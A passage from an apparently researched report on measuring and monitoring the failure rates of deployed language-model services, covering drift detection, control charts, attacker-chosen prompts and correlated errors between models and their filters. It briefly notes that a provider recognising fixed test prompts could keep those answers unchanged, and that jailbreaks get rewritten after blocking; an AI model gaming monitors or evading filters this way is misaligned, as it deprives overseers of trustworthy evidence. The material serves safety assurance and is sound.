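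A bound from tests with reasoning on may not apply after an operator turns reasoning down to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as if it had been trained only on correct advice, until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Kaplan's method can't check a rare-failure bound directly, because it detects shifts of a few percentage points and one percentage point is 1,000 failures per 100,000.

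Outsiders have noticed such changes since ChatGPT's early days. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. Those were openly different versions, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a large change under a single name. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in a test of long conversations with vulnerable or deluded users, and by October the balance had reversed. Different teams ran the August and October tests, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation.

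Fixed version names give only limited protection against changes after deployment. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times over two months and recorded the configuration code returned with each answer. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's answers. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, so a new code may not mean the model behaves differently.

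There is some evidence that many such changes are harmless. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. They tracked the probabilities each model gave for its first token and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those 19 endpoints served a dated GPT-4o version for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 codes. If changes came at random at the average rate, an endpoint would have a 19% chance of at least one within three months. But the rate varied widely between companies, from zero to 2.2 changes a year.

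### How long does it take to notice a doubling?

Suppose a provider audits 100,000 random conversations a day, and the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000. The provider will then find two failures a day on average instead of one. For now, assume that the judge makes no mistakes and failures are independent.

The simplest control chart raises an alarm when the number of failures in a single day reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of five, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 273 days at the old rate. At the new rate, it raises an alarm about once every 19 days, so it takes about 19 days on average to detect the doubling. It detects larger jumps much faster. If the rate rose tenfold, the chart would have a 97% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

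Small rises are easier to detect with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It uses a bet like that of Li and colleagues in the previous section, but against the old failure rate. The stake starts at 1, doubles with each failure and shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, each day. It usually shrinks overall while the old rate continues, and after a year it would typically be so small that a doubling of the failure rate would take about ten months to show. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

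With base-2 logarithms, the rule adds 1 to a score for each failure and subtracts 1.44 for each day, keeping the score at or above zero. Setting the alarm at 6.5 gives about one false alarm a year and detects a doubling of the failure rate in about ten days on average. At 100 million conversations a day, users would encounter about 20,000 failures in those ten days, half of them due to the increase.

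A provider may also want to update its reported failure rate every day. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one analysis of the data. Someone who recalculates it daily and waits for a striking result will be wrong much more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true rate, as long as that rate stays constant. Each day's interval excludes a rate if a bet against it, spread over many alternative rates, has won enough to rule it out.

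Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After 30 days and 30 failures, the ordinary interval runs from 0.67 to 1.43 per 100,000, while a typical confidence sequence runs from 0.54 to 1.68. A confidence sequence is also slow to reflect a change in the failure rate if it includes a lot of old data.

| Method | False alarms at the old rate | Time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
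| Alarm on any day with five failures | One in 273 days | 19 days |
| CUSUM | About one a year | 10 days |
| Confidence sequence that starts on the day of the change | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 13 days |
| Confidence sequence with 100 earlier days of data | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 6 weeks |

An imperfect judge makes these delays longer. The judge from the earlier example would raise about 100 false flags a day, which would hide the doubling unless people reviewed every flag, at a cost of about $500 a day. Even with that review, CUSUM would take about 12 days to detect the doubling, because the judge catches only four in five failures. Clustered failures can also set off false alarms, so a provider should count a cluster of failures from one user or one cause as a single event.

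The detection delay is inversely proportional to the original failure rate. At one in a million, detecting a doubling would take about 100 days with the same audit. User complaints might reveal it sooner. If 1% of affected users complained, a doubling from 1 to 2 failures per 100,000 would raise complaints from 10 to 20 a day, and a CUSUM could detect that in about two days. But complaint counts also change when people become more or less willing to complain. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback.

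Another approach is to look for any change in the service instead of a change in its failure rate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, compares the answers with an earlier set, and accumulates evidence in a way that allows continual checking. In tests, it detected a new model version, a different serving program and compressed weights at the next check, while a small change in temperature took 18 checks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues make such monitoring cheaper by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, since even a tiny change to the model can change which token is more likely.

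With these alarms, an outside assessor can learn within hours that a bound may be out of date. The alarms don't show whether failures have become more common, and a fixed set of prompts can miss a fault that affects only a few unusual conversations. A provider that recognises the test prompts could also keep its answers to them unchanged.

### Why the average doesn't protect against attackers

A low average failure rate places almost no limit on what an attacker can achieve with a carefully chosen prompt. Since P(x)q(x) is only one part of the sum that makes up p,

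q(x) ≤ p / P(x)

If p is one in a million, a prompt that accounts for one in 1,000 uses can fail at most 0.1% of the time. For a prompt that accounts for one in a billion uses, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Attackers can choose from an enormous number of such prompts, and the bound can hold even if one of them causes a failure every time.

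More data on past attacks wouldn't solve this problem, because attackers respond to defences. When a provider blocks a jailbreak, its success rate may drop to zero, but attackers can rewrite it until it works again. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. Such testing can show what attackers with a given amount of skill, time and access failed to do. But we can't apply the rule of three to their failed attempts to bound the success rate of later attacks, because the attempts aren't random draws from a fixed distribution.

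Attackers can also raise the average failure rate. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and one in 10,000 conversations soon uses it. That adds 5 failures per 100,000 conversations, which is 50 times a bound of one in a million.

### What should trigger reassessment

Zhao recommends that every reliability claim come with a review date and a list of changes that would require an earlier reassessment. The work needed to reassess a claim after a change depends on which part of the evidence the change affects.

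| What changes | How to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Service version | The provider's change log or, for outsiders, a monitoring alarm | Test the affected conversations, or the whole profile if the weights or reasoning setting changed |
| Mix of use | A category outgrows its share in the test, or a new one appears | Multiply the bound by M, or test that category |
| Judge or rubric | Stored outputs get different labels | Judge the stored test outputs again |
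| Attack methods | A new jailbreak works | Attack the current defences again |
| Failure rate | A CUSUM alarm | Stop relying on the bound until someone finds the cause |

Extra testing before release can make reassessment less frequent. If a service has to fail less than once in a million conversations and testing has established a bound of one in 10 million, any category can grow tenfold before the density-ratio bound reaches the limit. At the prices used earlier, the extra testing costs $540,000.

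After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual rollout. A gradual rollout can supply the evidence for a new bound. If 1% of 100 million daily conversations use the new version, three days without a failure bound the failure rate at one in a million, provided those users are typical and the provider audits all 3 million conversations. At one cent per conversation for an automated judge, the audit costs $30,000.

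With the smaller audit of 100,000 conversations a day, the same bound takes a month to establish and applies to the average failure rate over that month. A provider that changes its service every week would audit only 700,000 conversations with each version. Even with no failures, the bound would be about 4 in a million. A tighter bound would need evidence from before the release or from earlier versions.

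## Can combined safeguards support a lower failure rate?

A provider that can't afford enough tests for a tight bound may add a second safeguard instead. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 conversations, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches a user once in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, bounding the two rates separately takes 3,000 conversations without a harmful answer and 300 harmful answers without a miss. Bounding the combined rate directly takes 300,000 conversations without a harmful answer reaching a user. For an agent whose tasks cost $20 each, testing the safeguards separately would cost $66,000, compared with $6 million for testing them together.

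### When the same inputs are hard for both

The saving depends entirely on independence. Write q(x) for the per-prompt failure probability, as before, and m(x) for the chance that the filter lets through a bad answer to x. Bad answers then reach users at the rate

Σₓ P(x) q(x) m(x) = p m̄ + Cov(q, m)

where p and m̄ are the averages of q and m over the operational profile. The covariance is positive if the filter tends to miss more on the inputs where the model fails more. In this invented example, it accounts for almost all of the failures:

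| Inputs | Share of use | Model fails | Filter misses a bad answer | Bad answers reaching users, per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Other | 99% | Never | 0.5% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 50 |

Multiplying the averages predicts one failure per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate is 1 in 2,000. About half of the filter's 1% average miss rate comes from inputs where the model never fails. Eliminating those misses would roughly halve the average miss rate without preventing any failures. Cutting the filter's miss rate on the hard inputs from 50% to 25% would halve the number of failures.

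The team therefore needs the filter's miss rate on the model's own failures, in the proportions in which they occur. But measuring that rate eliminates the reduction in testing. The team can show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of these failures only if it catches 300 out of 300, and collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 conversations. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

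The theory comes from work on redundant programs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the average chance that both fail is

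p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ. This is the same formula as for a failed answer followed by a failed retry. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, even if their programmers never communicated. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, which replaces the variance with a covariance. A covariance can be negative, so two methods with different weaknesses could do better than independence.

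Taking a majority vote among several programs can increase the failure rate. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard enough that 60% of programs fail on it, and no program fails on the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, a single program fails on 60 on average, a vote of three programs fails on about 65, and a vote of very many fails on nearly 100, because most programs are wrong on each hard input.

### Programs written separately

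The best-known experiment on independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Without discussing it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program, which used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests.

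At least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. The shared faults came from students at both universities. For example, some forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test where the second did.

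Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while two randomly chosen versions both failed on about 13. Stopping whenever the two disagreed would therefore have cut undetected failures at least 54-fold. If versions had failed independently, the expected cut would have been about 1,900-fold.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of the million tests, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with an expected 115. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

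Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The paper's counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A program chosen at random had a 38% chance of failing these tests, and a majority vote among three random programs had a 31% chance, so voting gave little protection against these failures. The most common mistake, found in programs in all three languages, was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

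### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A filter is often a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it tended to accept wrong answers that matched its own.

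Some of this agreement could arise because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for that and still found shared errors among 38 models on ten benchmarks. On the paper's scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs of models with the most similar text patterns scored 0.17 and the least similar pairs scored 0.09. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference to the score. A developer could use text patterns to choose a filter, but the paper didn't test whether this makes the combined system more reliable.

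Correlated errors also limit how much voting helps. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the errors of seven models had an average correlation of 0.285. By the formula used earlier for repeated samples, the seven are equivalent to 2.6 independent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

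Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompts hardly helped. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of the allowed range, than on ordinary ones.

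Most of these results concern errors common enough to appear in a benchmark. The correlation could be weaker or stronger for one-in-a-million failures, but the results for unusual inputs are a reason to expect it to be at least as strong.

### Do more agents help?

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose a way to calculate the failure rate of a system of several agents without assuming that they fail independently or that the voting software always works. The calculation needs test results for each agent, the rule that combines their answers, and a usage log or an assumed operational profile. HIP-LLM, the method described earlier, turns the test results into a range for each agent's failure probability on each kind of demand. A network that represents the combination rule then converts these into ranges for the system, and the last step weights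 them by use. For a majority vote of three, the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the chance that the voting software fails and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail. No number of agents can reduce the result below v. To calculate Φ, the method assumes that a fraction γ of the best agent's failures has a cause that defeats all three agents, and that the agents otherwise fail independently.

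Tunctürk and colleagues tried this on an agent that reads images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists each chemical's official hazard codes. Each of three models read the pages for nine chemicals ten times. They assumed a usage profile in which 80% of use involves chemicals with more than one code.

| Configuration | Failures in the test | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
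| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% |
| Vote, calculated from the separate results | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting software failed on 5% of demands, the calculated range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which overlaps with Gemini's range. The vote failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a code. Only one of the two remaining answers included the code, so it didn't get a majority.

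The 90 runs covered only nine chemicals, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent runs would be. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the range was 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 5% to 41% for the vote.

The method also can't represent a shared cause that affects only the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, even though the vote depends mainly on whether they fail together. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the top of the calculated range by only about one percentage point, because γ applies to GPT-5-mini's failures and it had none in the test. On chemicals with several codes, if Gemini's and Qwen's failures were independent, both models would fail on about 4% of runs. If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, the figure would be 10%. None of their failures coincided in the test, but all of Gemini's came from a single chemical.

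Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents can make a reliability claim easier to defend without making the system more reliable. They advise developers to compare the vote's performance with that of the best single agent, not the average one, and to test the voting software like any other component.

### A checker that may be perfect

Multiplying two probabilities is sound in one case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex system, A, and a much simpler one, B, either of which can prevent an accident on its own. The paper bases this arrangement on the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a simple hard-wired system backed up a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code.

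Instead of asking how often B fails, they ask how likely it is that B has any fault that could ever make it fail. Call this probability p_B, and let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand. An accident requires A to fail and B to have a fault. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B, so it can't be more likely on difficult demands than on easy ones. Therefore,

P(accident on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

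This is true even if a faulty B fails every time A does.

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could undermine both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to A and B, in which case they assume that the system always fails. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing p_B to 1 in 10,000 would only halve it, because C would remain. Littlewood and Rushby think that a C below 1 in 100,000 may be hard to justify.

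This figure is an average over the possibilities the assessor considers, so it does not predict the failure rate users will see. Leaving C aside, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and no failures get through, and a 1% chance that as many as 1 in 1,000 conversations fail. In the second case, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 failures a day. A single failure that B should have stopped disproves the claim that B is perfect.

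### Which checks on language models could qualify?

A filter that uses a language model to recognise harmful text can't qualify, because nobody can credibly claim that it will never miss anything. Its p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, is practically 1, so the product is about the same as the model's own failure rate.

The best candidates are short, conventional programs that enforce an exact rule about actions. For example, a bank's software could refuse any refund above $200 that an employee hasn't approved, or a coding agent's account could lack permission to change a live database. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, and perhaps prove that the code implements it, without understanding the model. That evidence remains valid when the model changes. If a new model attempted a forbidden action in 1 in 100 tasks instead of 1 in 1,000, p_B would still be 1 in 100, and the product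 would be 1 in 10,000.

A rule has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because fuel had stopped reaching their tanks, although there was plenty elsewhere on the plane. A separate system monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still sending correct commands, but these never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby recommend checking conditions that matter for the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank holds, instead of whether each component meets its own specification. Similarly, a limit of $200 per refund doesn't stop an assistant from making 50 refunds of $199 to the same customer, but a daily limit on each customer's total refunds does.

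False alarms also have a cost. A check that wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100 million daily conversations stops 100,000 acceptable ones.

Most failures in text can't be caught by an exact rule. A program can compare a dose in a database field with the maximum in an official table, but it can't determine whether a paragraph of advice is safe for a particular child. If a language model has to extract the dose from the paragraph first, the check is only as reliable as that model. The product bound is therefore much more useful for agents, whose actions pass through software that can block them, than for chat services, where the answer itself can cause harm.
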